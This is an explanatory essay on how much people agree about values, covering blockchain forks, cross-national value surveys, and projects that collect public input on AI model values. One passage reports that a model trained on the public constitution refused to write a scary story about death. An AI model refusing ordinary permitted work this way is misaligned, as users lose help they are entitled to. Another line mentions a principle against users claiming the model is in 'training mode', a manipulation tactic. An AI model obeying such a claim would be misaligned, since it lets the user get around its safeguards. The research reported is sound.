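### Agreeing on fewer things

A group needs less agreement if its members can decide most questions for themselves. Suppose a community has a 90% chance of unanimous support for each of its common rules, independently of the others. The chance that everyone accepts all the rules is 35% with ten rules and 73% with three. In Bitcoin, users of the Core and Knots software could share a chain while each node set its own data limits.

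The arrangement broke down because Knots users believed that other people's choices burdened them. A node that did not pass on an image must still download it if a miner includes it in a block. Local autonomy therefore works best where choices have little effect on outsiders, and people may disagree about whether a choice affects others.

They may also disagree about what a short list of rules would contain. Ohm wanted Bitcoin to "do one thing, and do it well", meaning payments, but enforcing that required seven new restrictions. Opponents, who wanted fewer rules, could equally claim that the simplest system accepts any transaction whose sender pays the fee.

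Another way to allow local differences is to attach smaller networks, each with its own rules, to a common chain. In 2015, Paul Sztorc proposed a version of this for Bitcoin, called drivechains. The networks still need some common rules, because money has to move between them. The Block's *eCash Drivechains* describes a design in which miners vote for three to six months before a group of withdrawals can return to the main chain, and a majority of miners could steal the money.

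### Leaving with a copy

Bitcoin never adopted Sztorc's idea. The Block attributes this kind of stalemate to the need for near-unanimous agreement among developers, miners and exchanges, which gives any organised group of them an effective veto. In October 2026, Sztorc's company's drivechains went live on a separate copy of Bitcoin called eCash, which did not need the consent of people who preferred Bitcoin as it was. Bitcoin holders received one eCash coin for each bitcoin they held, according to Business News This Week's *eCash Hard Fork Brings an App Ecosystem to Bitcoin*, which carries the launch announcement.

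The right to leave can also protect a community from its largest voters. In 2020, the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a blockchain for social media. He gained control of the network's votes with help from exchanges that held their customers' tokens. Many users moved to a copy called Hive, which kept their posts and balances but left out the company's stake. Even the threat of such a move can make a majority more willing to compromise.

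Copying a ledger is easy, but splitting from the original chain creates other problems. Faridi (2026), in *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal*, warned that the two chains in the BIP 110 dispute had no replay protection. Without it, a payment signed for one chain may also be valid on the other, so a person who spends coins on one can lose them on both. A new chain also starts with fewer miners, which makes it easier to attack. And some assets cannot be copied. If a company promises to exchange its tokens for dollars, a split doubles the tokens but not the dollars it holds, so the company has to choose which chain's tokens to honour.

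Splitting a chain increases agreement by sorting people, without changing anyone's mind. If 80% of a community favours a rule and 20% opposes it, two random members agree 68% of the time. After a clean split, everyone on each chain agrees about the rule. But if the next dispute is unrelated to the first and divides people in the same proportion, agreement on each chain is back at 68%. To give everyone their way on ten unrelated yes-or-no questions, a community might need as many as 1,024 chains. Most of them would have too few users and miners to be worth joining.

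## How much the world's people differ in their values

Most disagreement about values is between people who live in the same country. Widening a group from one country to the whole world therefore lowers average pairwise agreement by only a few percentage points, at least on the questions that international surveys ask. Dividing humanity by country would also raise agreement on values far less than a blockchain community's split over a rule can raise agreement on that rule, since such a split can leave everyone on each side agreeing about it.

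### Disagreement within countries and between them

Suppose 60% of people in one country support a policy, and 80% do in another country of the same size. Two random residents of the first country agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and two random residents of the second agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The average is 0.60. In the two countries together, 70% support the policy, so two random people from the combined population agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

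Agreement falls because half of all random pairs now contain one person from each country, and these mixed pairs agree 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). The drop is small because mixed pairs agree only slightly less often than same-country pairs do on average.

By the same figures, 42% of pairs in the combined population disagree, and 40% would if people were paired only with others from their own country. The difference of two percentage points is the disagreement between countries, which is about 5% of the total. Population geneticists use the same measure, called the fixation index, to compare the genes of different populations.

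| Support in country A | Support in country B | Average agreement within countries | Agreement in the combined population | Share of disagreement between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0% |
| 60% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 5% |
| 36% | 64% | 0.54 | 0.50 | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 64% |
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 100% |

For two countries of equal size, the loss of agreement is half the square of the gap in support. A gap of 20 points lowers agreement by two points, and a gap of 80 points lowers it by 32. The measure is not very sensitive to moderate gaps, even when they matter politically. If support is 36% in one country and 64% in the other, the two would vote in opposite directions by clear margins, yet 92% of the disagreement would be within the countries.

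### Countries and ethnic groups in the surveys

The World Values Survey and its European counterpart have asked people about religion, work, trust, family and politics since 1981. In *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (2015), Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg used the answers from 76 countries up to 2008 to measure the chance that two residents of the same country answer a random question differently. That chance averaged 52.9% and ranged from 42.7% in Jordan to 60.2% in Zambia.

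Desmet and colleagues found that differences between ethnic groups accounted, on average, for only 1.2% of the disagreement within a country. When they treated whole countries as the groups, the share was 7.4%. Even in India, where ethnic groups differed most, the share between ethnic groups was below 7.4%. In the version published in 2017, they also conclude that values vary far more within ethnic groups than between them.

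If compatriots disagree 52.9% of the time, and 7.4% of all disagreement lies between countries, then two people picked from all the countries together disagree about 57% of the time. Average pairwise agreement falls from about 47% within a country to about 43% worldwide. Two random Zambians would disagree slightly more often than two random people from the combined population. This is only a rough estimate for humanity, partly because survey samples are not proportional to countries' populations. India and China would make up more than a third of a true random sample of humanity.

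By the same calculation, dividing a typical country along ethnic lines would raise agreement by less than one percentage point. The correlation between a country's ethnic diversity and its disagreement about values was practically zero. Pakistan and Egypt have many ethnic groups but fairly uniform answers, while Germany and South Korea have less ethnic diversity but more disagreement.

A person's values are still related to their ethnicity. In the average country, ethnic groups differed by a statistically significant amount on 43% of the questions, compared with the 5% expected by chance. But in a large survey, even a small difference can be significant. Age, sex, education and income together explained 2.7% of the variation in answers, and adding ethnicity raised this to 4.1%, so one person's answer remained very hard to predict.

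The choice of questions may understate the differences between ethnic groups. To compare countries, Desmet and colleagues had to drop 74 questions about circumstances in a single country. Ethnic and linguistic groups may disagree most about local issues that don't fit a worldwide survey, such as whether Catalonia should be independent or which language schools in Quebec should use.

Small differences between groups can also have large effects. In *Breakdowns of social consensus*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortin and Wacziarg (2016) estimate that civil conflict becomes 17% more likely when the overlap between ethnicity and values rises by one standard deviation. Total disagreement about values had no such effect, and may have made conflict slightly less likely. One plausible reason is that an ethnic group can organise around an opinion its members share, whereas people who disagree with their relatives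 and neighbours have no obvious side to join.

### The price of a larger state

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore argue in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997) and a later book that a larger state can spread the cost of government over more taxpayers, but has to impose one policy on people with more varied preferences.

In their basic model, people live along a line, and the further they live from the government, the less they like its policy. An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose that running a government costs €16 billion a year whatever the population, and that the average person's loss from unwanted policy grows in proportion to the country's size:

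| Population | Tax per person | Average loss from unwanted policy | Total cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | €4,000 | €1,000 | €5,000 |
| 8 million | €2,000 | €2,000 | €4,000 |
| 16 million | €1,000 | €4,000 | €5,000 |

The best size is eight million. People at the ends of the line lose twice the average but pay the same tax, so they have the strongest reason to secede. Alesina and Spolaore concluded that if people can vote on borders and the centre does not compensate those far away, the world will have more and smaller countries than is efficient.

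The model links size and variety very strongly. When two neighbouring countries of equal size on the line merge, their people's preferences don't overlap, and three-quarters of the variance in the new state is between the two old countries. Among real countries, 7.4% of disagreement was between countries, even in a comparison that spanned the globe. Judging by the survey questions, most mergers would therefore add much less disagreement than they do in the model. China and Indonesia, which have enormous populations, also had comparatively low levels of disagreement. But measured disagreement was higher in democracies (correlation 0.59), and people in non-democracies may be less willing to express unpopular opinions.

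Alesina and Spolaore's argument remains more convincing for policies on which people's preferences depend on where they live, such as the official language or the location of the capital. A currency union between a country that exports oil and one that imports it can also cause serious conflicts of interest, even if their citizens have the same views on trust, religion and family.

### A widely shared order of values

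People's values look much more alike when researchers compare national averages. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) combined surveys from 63 countries in which people rated values such as honesty, social justice and wealth as guiding principles in their own lives. The scale ran from −1, for values people opposed, to 7, for values of supreme importance. They grouped the values into ten types and ranked the types by average importance.

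On average, people rated benevolence (honesty, loyalty and helping people close to oneself) highest. They rated self-direction (independent thought and action) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) next, and power last. The order was nearly the same in broad samples from 13 countries, among teachers in 56 countries and among students in 54. In the broad samples, the median correlation between one country's ratings and the average of the others was 0.92, and the lowest, for Chile, was 0.80.

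Black African samples were the main exception. Teachers and students in these samples rated conformity highest and self-direction unusually low, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. Students' ratings in the six African countries had an average correlation of 0.73 with the worldwide ratings.

Schwartz and Bardi suggest that societies everywhere teach the values that help groups function, starting with the cooperation that families depend on, but they present this only as a plausible explanation. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* found the typical adult order already present among 3,088 children aged 7 to 11. All six countries in that study were in Europe, North America or Oceania, so it could not test the African exception.

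A high correlation between countries is weak evidence that individuals agree. If 55% of people in every country rank honesty above freedom, the national results are identical, but two random people agree only 50.5% of the time. In the same way, countries can have nearly the same average values while their citizens give different answers to more than half of all survey questions.

A high correlation between two groups' average ratings does not rule out real differences between them. The teachers' and students' average ratings had a correlation of 0.93, but the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten value types. Teachers cared more about tradition and security, and students cared more about pleasure and achievement.

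Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how far people within each country shared the same values, rather than only comparing national averages. Using three collections of surveys, the largest with 84,887 people in 62 countries, they found more consensus than disagreement about value priorities across countries. Conformity was the only value whose pattern might justify treating it as shared by a national culture. Their conclusion fits the small share of variation between countries in the World Values Survey, although the two studies measured different things.

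### Forty million choices about car accidents

The Moral Machine experiment studied specific choices rather than general values. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) built a website that showed each visitor 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes had failed. The visitor chose whether the car would stay on course or swerve, and different characters would die in each case. The characters could be people or pets, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, and of high or low social status. The dilemmas also varied in how many characters would die, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

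The site collected nearly 40 million decisions in ten languages, from 233 countries and territories. Visitors generally preferred to spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones.

The researchers then sorted 130 countries by the strength of these preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists largely of Latin America, along with France and some places with historical ties to France. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where visitors also had a weaker preference for sparing people over pets. All three clusters showed a similar preference for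 sparing pedestrians who obeyed the law.

The regions differed mostly in how strongly people held a preference, rather than in its direction. The clusters group countries by their average choices, so they do not measure how often two visitors from the same country disagreed.

Anyone who found the website could take part. Those who answered its optional questions about themselves were mostly university-educated men in their twenties or thirties. Enlarging such a sample reduces random error but doesn't make it more representative. The experiment could understate the differences between countries if young graduates with internet access are more alike across countries than other people are. It could also exaggerate them if the site attracted different kinds of people in different countries.

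### Countries have moved apart, but perhaps not people

The World Values Survey interviewed 406,185 people in the 76 countries it visited more than once between 1981 and 2022. National averages tended to move further apart on 27 of the 40 questions about values that it asked every time. The gaps widened most on questions about tolerance and individual freedom. The spread of national averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61% on whether euthanasia is, mainly because rich Western countries became more permissive while many others changed little. Most of the widening happened in the earlier decades, with no significant increase between the 2000s and the 2010s.

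At the same time, neighbouring countries have come to resemble one another more. Wealth alone does not determine the direction of change. Average income roughly doubled in both Hong Kong and Canada between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada, which widened the gap between them by half.

Divergence between countries need not reduce agreement among their people taken together. In the first surveys of Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the latest, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. If the two populations were of equal size, average pairwise agreement would have changed as follows:

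| Pairs | First surveys | Latest surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Two people from the same country | 54% | 60% |
| One person from each country | 54% | 51% |
| Two people from the combined population | 54% | 55% |

The countries moved apart, and the share of disagreement that was between countries rose from 0.5% to 11%. But Australians came to agree with one another so much more that overall agreement increased slightly. Across all the countries, disagreement within borders has risen in some and fallen in others, with no general trend. The evidence that national averages have diverged is therefore stronger than the evidence that humanity as a whole agrees less than it did in 1981.

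### Translation and styles of answering

Comparisons between countries assume that the same answer means the same thing everywhere. For the value ratings, researchers used 39 language versions and checked them by back-translation, translating each one back into the original language to reveal changes in meaning. Remaining errors would tend to make countries look more different, so they are unlikely to explain why so many countries share the same order of values.

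People also use rating scales differently. Suppose everyone in two countries holds the same opinion, but people in one express it as an 8 out of 10 and people in the other, who avoid high scores, as a 6. All of the measured disagreement would be between the countries, and none of it would be real. Schwartz and Bardi corrected for this by shifting each sample's ratings to a common average. The correction preserves the order of values but erases any real difference in how much people care about values in general.

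Other habits can hide differences between countries. A person may call herself obedient because she is more obedient than her neighbours, even if foreigners would find her rebellious. When people in every country compare themselves with those around them, national averages look too similar. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this effect and for differences in how people use rating scales, and concluded that neither explained their results.

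It is harder to rule out that people everywhere give the answer that sounds best, since few want to admit that they value wealth above honesty. Schwartz and Bardi cite evidence against this, but only from Finland and Israel, where people who try to make a good impression do not consistently rate the popular values higher. They also report that rating abstract words on a numerical scale does not suit everyone. In six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the answers did not distinguish several types of value. Unreliable answers may explain part of the African exception, though African samples without this problem had the same unusual order of values.

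The disagreement index has a different weakness. It treats answers of 7 and 8 as being as far apart as answers of 1 and 10, and it rises with the number of possible answers. This hardly affects the share of disagreement between ethnic groups, which Desmet and colleagues found was also about 1% for yes-or-no questions.

### Agreeing about fairness and disagreeing about a law

Two people who both put fairness first may want opposite tax laws, because one thinks fair shares are equal and the other thinks people should keep what they earn. Suppose 90% of a population considers fairness important, so that two random people agree about its importance 82% of the time. If those who consider it important divide evenly between equal shares, shares according to need and shares according to contribution, two random people agree on what to do only 28% of the time.

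People who share a definition can still disagree about a law because they weigh values differently or expect different consequences. Two voters who rank security above privacy may disagree about a bill that lets the police read private messages if only one of them believes it would prevent attacks. In the World Values Survey, people disagreed more about politics, society and the environment than about their perceptions of life. This fits the idea that policy questions divide people more, but the questions also differed in subject and in how many answers they allowed.

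The Moral Machine shows how much the form of a question matters. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving ruled out choosing between accident victims by age or sex, a principle that many people would accept. Visitors to the Moral Machine website, who had to choose, strongly favoured the young. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later added the option of treating both sides equally, most people chose it when the victims differed in traits such as sex or social status. Anyone who asks the public what values an AI model should follow faces the same difficulty, because people who support a principle may not follow it when they have to decide a particular case.

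The United Nations met a similar problem with human rights. In 1948, its General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Turning the declaration into treaties took until 1966, and governments divided the rights between two of them, one on civil and political rights, which China has never ratified, and one on economic and social rights, which the United States has never ratified. The treaties' greater detail was only one of several obstacles, because UN membership had more than doubled since 1948 and, unlike the declaration, the treaties were binding.

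People can also agree more easily on specific questions than on general ones. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's discussions before the declaration, reported that people with opposed ideologies could accept the same list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. A religious conservative and a secular liberal may both support a ban on torture, one believing that people are made in God's image and the other that suffering is bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement" and argues that judges and legislators often rely on such agreements to make decisions without settling their deeper differences.

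## Asking the public what values an AI model should follow

A company that wants its AI model to follow the public's values can ask people to vote on general rules or to judge the model's answers to specific requests. Researchers have tried both since 2023. The rules chosen by vote had wide support, partly because the selection method left out the ones people disputed.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

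Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses a training method called Constitutional AI. The model produces pairs of responses and judges which better fits a principle from a written list, the "constitution", and these judgements guide its training. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to write such a list.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a process involving 1,002 American adults, recruited by a survey company to match the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have read and talked about generative AI, because pilots without this filter had attracted a lot of spam. They used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers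 kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that a constitution could not affect. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, so the average participant voted on at most about one in seven of the remaining statements.

### How Polis looks for common ground

Choosing the statements with the most votes could let a large group outvote a small one every time, so Polis first sorts participants into opinion groups. It places people who voted alike close together on a two-dimensional map and looks for clusters. In this case it found two. Huang and colleagues then estimated the chance that a random member of each group would agree with a given statement, and multiplied these chances to get the statement's *group-aware consensus* score.

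In an invented example, one opinion group has 800 members and the other has 200:

| Statement | Support in the group of 800 | Support in the group of 200 | Support overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should tell the truth | 95% | 90% | 94% | 0.86 |
| The AI should avoid slang | 95% | 30% | 82% | 0.29 |
| The AI should keep its answers short | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |

The rule about slang has slightly more support overall than the rule about short answers, but its score is less than half as high because most of the smaller group rejects it.

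The score is also the chance that a panel with one random member from each group would agree unanimously. Adding opinion groups therefore lowers it, but adding more people with the same mix of views doesn't. If every group supports a statement at 85%, the score is 0.72 with two groups, 0.61 with three and 0.44 with five. A cut-off that suits a national survey could exclude almost every statement in a worldwide survey with more groups, even if support within each group were just as high.

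The real statements had a median score of 0.70 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.96. Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution, to compare the two lists fairly. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which requires about 85% support in both groups. Fewer than half of the statements passed, but that share depends on the length of Anthropic's constitution. A shorter constitution would have raised the cut-off and made the public seem to agree on fewer statements.

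### What the cut-off left out

Under one proposed statement, the AI would put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and under another it would put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the two groups, so the public constitution has no rule for that conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they included each principle independently and left the trade-offs to the model.

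Dropping disputed statements raises measured agreement, just as DAO votes look more united when unpopular ideas never reach a ballot. Suppose that 95% of people support each of five broad principles, and 60% support each of five rules about which principle should win when they clash. Two randomly chosen people would agree about a statement 71% of the time on average. Keeping only the broad principles raises that figure to 90.5%, but leaves the model with no guidance for cases where the principles clash.

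The final list partly fits this pattern. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) contains 75 principles, and some give a model very little direction. Under these principles, the model should choose the response that has "the most good qualities", or the one that is "most worthwhile", "more convenient" or "most acceptable".

A better check uses the 21 example statements that the researchers wrote to start the vote, eight of which they labelled potentially controversial. Ten of the other thirteen have a close counterpart among the 75 principles, but only one of those eight does, a rule against endorsing conspiracy theories. The seven without a counterpart include protecting free speech even when the content may be harmful, giving priority to marginalised communities, and supporting democracy. Matching statements to principles takes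 some judgement, but a few doubtful matches would not explain a gap this wide.

Some quite specific principles passed, such as not showing users how to harm themselves and not falling for a user's claim that the model is in "training mode". Supporting democracy did not pass, although it is at least as general as many of the principles that did. Vagueness alone therefore did not decide which principles passed. The disputed statements more often said whose interests or which values should come first. A model needs such a rule when popular principles conflict, for example when the most helpful answer to a question about drug doses is also the most dangerous one.

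### The model that followed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two scored almost identically on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, which only the public principles mentioned. Human raters found the two about equally helpful and Anthropic's slightly more harmless.

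Individual principles sometimes had visible effects. The public list includes a preference for the response that is "least scary", and the public model refused to tell a scary story about death, which the other model wrote. Probably few of the people who voted for the principle had horror stories in mind. Examples like this are only suggestive, because the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

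Anthropic kept its own constitution instead of adopting the public one. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this project.

*What are human values* (2024) addressed conflicts more directly. A language model interviewed 500 Americans about what an AI should pay attention to when responding to three deliberately divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation. Their judgments were combined into a "moral graph", a map of which values people consider improvements on others. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and about as many thought the graph was fair even if their own value did not come out on top. This is evidence that participants accepted the process, though they may still disagree about abortion.

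### Ranking answers instead of rules

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged specific responses rather than the Model Spec itself. Each person read between five and twenty requests for which the right response is debatable, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

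OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% does not measure how much participants agreed with one another. Suppose it means that 80% of people sided with the model on an average comparison between two responses. If the split was 80 to 20 on every comparison, two random participants would agree 68% of the time. If people were unanimous on every comparison but sided against the model on a fifth of them, they would always agree. OpenAI accepts that disagreement among participants can reveal cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone, but it left that question to future research.

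Where participants differed from the Model Spec, researchers and a reasoning model proposed changes to the text, and OpenAI's staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update*, OpenAI clarified its rule on political content, declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences and deferred a change on erotica. The participants had judged each answer by itself, without considering wider risks such as mass political persuasion, and OpenAI did not ask them about the final wording. The public's influence was therefore advisory, and it came through changes to the Model Spec rather than direct training on the participants' rankings.

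OpenAI has continued this work. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dataset that pairs contested requests with criteria written by the crowd for judging the responses. Scores based on these criteria predicted human rankings that were not used to construct the scores. The criteria also help explain disagreements. Two people may dislike the same answer, one because it lectures the user and the other because it leaves out a risk, and a ranking alone would not distinguish them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback in which the company is investing.

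### When the choices hide the disagreement

People can only express a disagreement if their options differ on the point they disagree about. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues at Meta surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and found that people's preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading language models. If a model writes four similar answers to a question about family duty, a traditional reader and a secular one may pick the same answer because neither is offered the one they would prefer.

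Zhang and colleagues therefore told a model to write its candidate answers together and make them reflect different values. Training methods then learned people's differing preferences more successfully. They used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons from the same five countries. More than 2,500 of its requests have judgements from at least ten people, so other researchers can measure disagreement on the same question. The project preserved these differences for developers to deal with later, and did not try to resolve them or agree on a list of rules.

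In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that developers often drop examples from preference datasets when annotators disagree, treating the disagreement as noise. Like a consensus cut-off, this makes the population a model learns from appear more united than the real one. In a small test, four models responded to 91 invented prompts involving conflicting goals, disagreement between the people affected or missing information. Only 13.7% of the responses recognised the difficulty and handled it properly. Bao and colleagues present the test as an illustration, not an estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use.

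### What comparisons in pairs cannot reveal

Even if developers keep every answer, the format can conceal how people are divided. Most preference data comes from people who see two responses and choose one. Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, showed that pooled choices of this kind cannot distinguish a population with random preferences from one split into opposed camps. Their example has two populations that rank three options. In one, all six rankings are equally common. In the other, half the people rank the options ABC and the other half CBA:

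| | All six rankings equally common | Half ABC, half CBA |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer B to C | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer A to C | 50% | 50% |
| Choose A as the best of three | 33% | 50% |
| Choose B as the best of three | 33% | 0% |
| Choose C as the best of three | 33% | 50% |

The two populations give the same result for each pair of options, so average pairwise agreement on these comparisons is also the same. But a developer should respond to them differently. In the divided population, the developer could give everyone their first choice by offering two versions of a model, one for A and one for C, or choose B as a compromise that nobody ranks last. In the random population, offering A and C would give only two-thirds of people their first choice, and a third would rank B last.

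Questions with three options are enough to distinguish these two populations, but Ouaguenouni and colleagues proved that no fixed number of options is always enough. For any number, some populations give the same answers to questions with up to that many options but different answers to questions with one more.

Pairwise comparisons can be enough if we know something else about people's preferences. For example, we might know that they follow the Plackett–Luce model, in which each option has a fixed strength and people choose it in proportion to that strength, or that they are single-peaked. These two assumptions can lead to very different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose people split evenly on every pair of options among A, B and C. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the options are equally strong and all six rankings are equally common. If preferences are single-peaked with B in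 the middle, nobody ranks B last, so the half who prefer A to B must rank the options ABC and the half who prefer C to B must rank them CBA.

This matters for training because developers commonly use a *reward model*, which learns from human choices to score a language model's responses. As Bao and colleagues note, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Plackett–Luce model for pairs. A reward model of this kind trained on the data in the table would give A, B and C the same score, as if people were indifferent among them, even if every person had a firm preference.

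Pooling the choices causes the problem as much as collecting them in pairs does. If a dataset records who made each choice, and the same people judge several pairs, researchers can see how the choices go together. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the divided population, compared with only a third in the random one. Complete rankings avoid the problem for the options they cover, so OpenAI's rankings of four responses contain information that pooled pairs would lose. Adding participants to a dataset without this information would only make the 50% figure more precise.

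### Whether discussion brings people closer

The people in these projects mostly gave their opinions alone. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a language model could help people with different views find common ground, and published the results in 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It worked in four steps:

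1. About five people each wrote down their opinion on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafted several possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the best from these predictions.
3. The members read the leading statement and wrote criticisms of it.
4. The system wrote revised statements in response, and the members chose between them.

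More than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Members' opinions also moved closer together, and agreement rose by about eight percentage points on average. Groups that exchanged opinions directly did not converge in this way. The same team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population.

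Opinions changed little. On an evenly split question, eight points corresponds to about four people in 100 changing sides, which leaves a split of 54 to 46. The chance that two random people agree then rises from 50% to 50.3%. The system was better at finding words that people with different opinions could accept than at bringing their opinions together. That is useful to a group that needs a joint statement, but the statement, like a popular principle, may leave the underlying dispute unresolved.

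The experiments have other limits. The system did not check facts or keep the discussion on topic. Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, pointed out that some minorities may be too small to influence a group's statement, even if the decision affects them most. A minority that makes up 2% of the population would have no member in about nine out of ten groups of five.

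Discussions outside the laboratory often leave some of the decision to a vote. In *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, Yang and Bachmann (2025) studied the Kultur Komitee in the Swiss city of Winterthur, where randomly invited residents distribute money for the arts. Of 300 people invited, 37 accepted, and 35 attended the final meeting in April 2024. They had already voted online on 56 projects. At the meeting they talked first in groups with similar tastes, so that unusual interests were heard, and then in mixed groups.

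The committee used a voting method for half the budget and discussion for the other half. The method gave each member an equal share of the money, which could go only to projects that member had voted for. With roughly CHF 190,000 to divide, each share came to about CHF 5,400, so seven people who shared an unusual preference could fund a project of up to about CHF 38,000. The method selected 18 projects and discussion selected another 17. The committee could allocate the whole budget without its members having to want the same projects because a budget can be divided, unlike a single model's answer to a question about abortion.

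Yang and Bachmann's other case was vTaiwan, a public consultation process that has used Polis for national issues in Taiwan. At a meeting on AI regulation in December 2024, the organisers used a map of participants' opinions to choose the most divisive statements to discuss, then asked people to mark their positions on a scale so that everyone could see any shifts. Under this approach, most of the discussion time goes to statements that consensus voting discards. But a single meeting has no comparison group, so a shift in opinion could come from the discussion, from new information or from people adjusting their answers because others could see them.

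Simulations can compare ways of organising a discussion, though their results depend heavily on their assumptions. Mehra, Sreenivas and Larson (2023), in *Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections*, simulated 100 voters, 80 from a majority and 20 from a minority, choosing five of 50 options. After hearing a speaker, each listener moved part of the way towards the speaker's opinion of an option, unless their opinions were too far apart. Discussion generally led to choices that satisfied and represented more voters, especially when people heard a wide range of views. However, the model didn't allow listeners to become more hostile, so it cannot predict whether a real discussion would bring people together or drive them apart.

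### An experiment that nobody has run

None of these projects varied the number of participants while keeping everything else the same, so none of them tests whether a larger group would agree less about an AI model's values. Comparing one project with another doesn't help either, because each measured something different:

| Project | Participants | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral graph | 500 Americans | Share who felt well represented | 89% |
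| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 Americans | Support across two opinion groups, multiplied | Median of 0.70 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Agreement with a model applying the Model Spec | About 80% |
| Habermas Machine | Groups of about five in the UK | Preference for its statements over a human mediator's | 56% |

Part of the test would need no new data, because Huang and colleagues published their anonymised votes. Anyone could repeat their selection with random subsets of 100, 300 and 1,000 participants. Since the subsets would come from the same population, larger ones should give more precise estimates of support, but not systematically lower ones. If Polis detected more opinion groups in larger subsets, though, that alone would lower the scores.

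More participants also propose more statements, which subsets cannot reproduce. The 2023 project had roughly one usable statement for every four people. At the same rate, 100,000 participants would produce about 27,000 statements, and someone who votes on 38 of them would see about one in 700. Duplicates would reduce the total, perhaps by a lot, but each person would still know much less about what the others had proposed.

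Measuring that effect would take a new experiment. Researchers could draw people from one population, assign them at random to separate consultations of 50, 500 and 5,000 participants, and use the same cut-off for passing a statement in each. They would need to count how many statements pass and test whether those statements settle a fixed set of difficult requests. Without that test, people in the largest consultation could appear to agree the most only because the statements they passed settled the fewest requests.

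## Choosing one set of values for an AI system that serves many people

A developer who knew exactly what every member of the public wanted would still have to decide how an AI system should act when their wishes conflict. The developer could combine people's rankings with a voting rule, predict what people would want if they were better informed, look for principles that opposing sides can accept, or give different groups different systems. Having more people makes some of these methods harder and barely affects others. Some researchers claim more generally that any process of agreement can handle only a limited number of people and values.

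### Talking until everyone's estimates match

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) models n agents, some people and some AI systems, discussing k objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective gives a score between zero and one to each of the D situations the AI system might face. The agents start with different beliefs about which situation they are in, and each has some private information. In every round, they announce the scores they expect and update their beliefs after hearing from the others. They agree once any two of them expect scores within a small distance ε of each other on every objective, with probability above 1 − δ.

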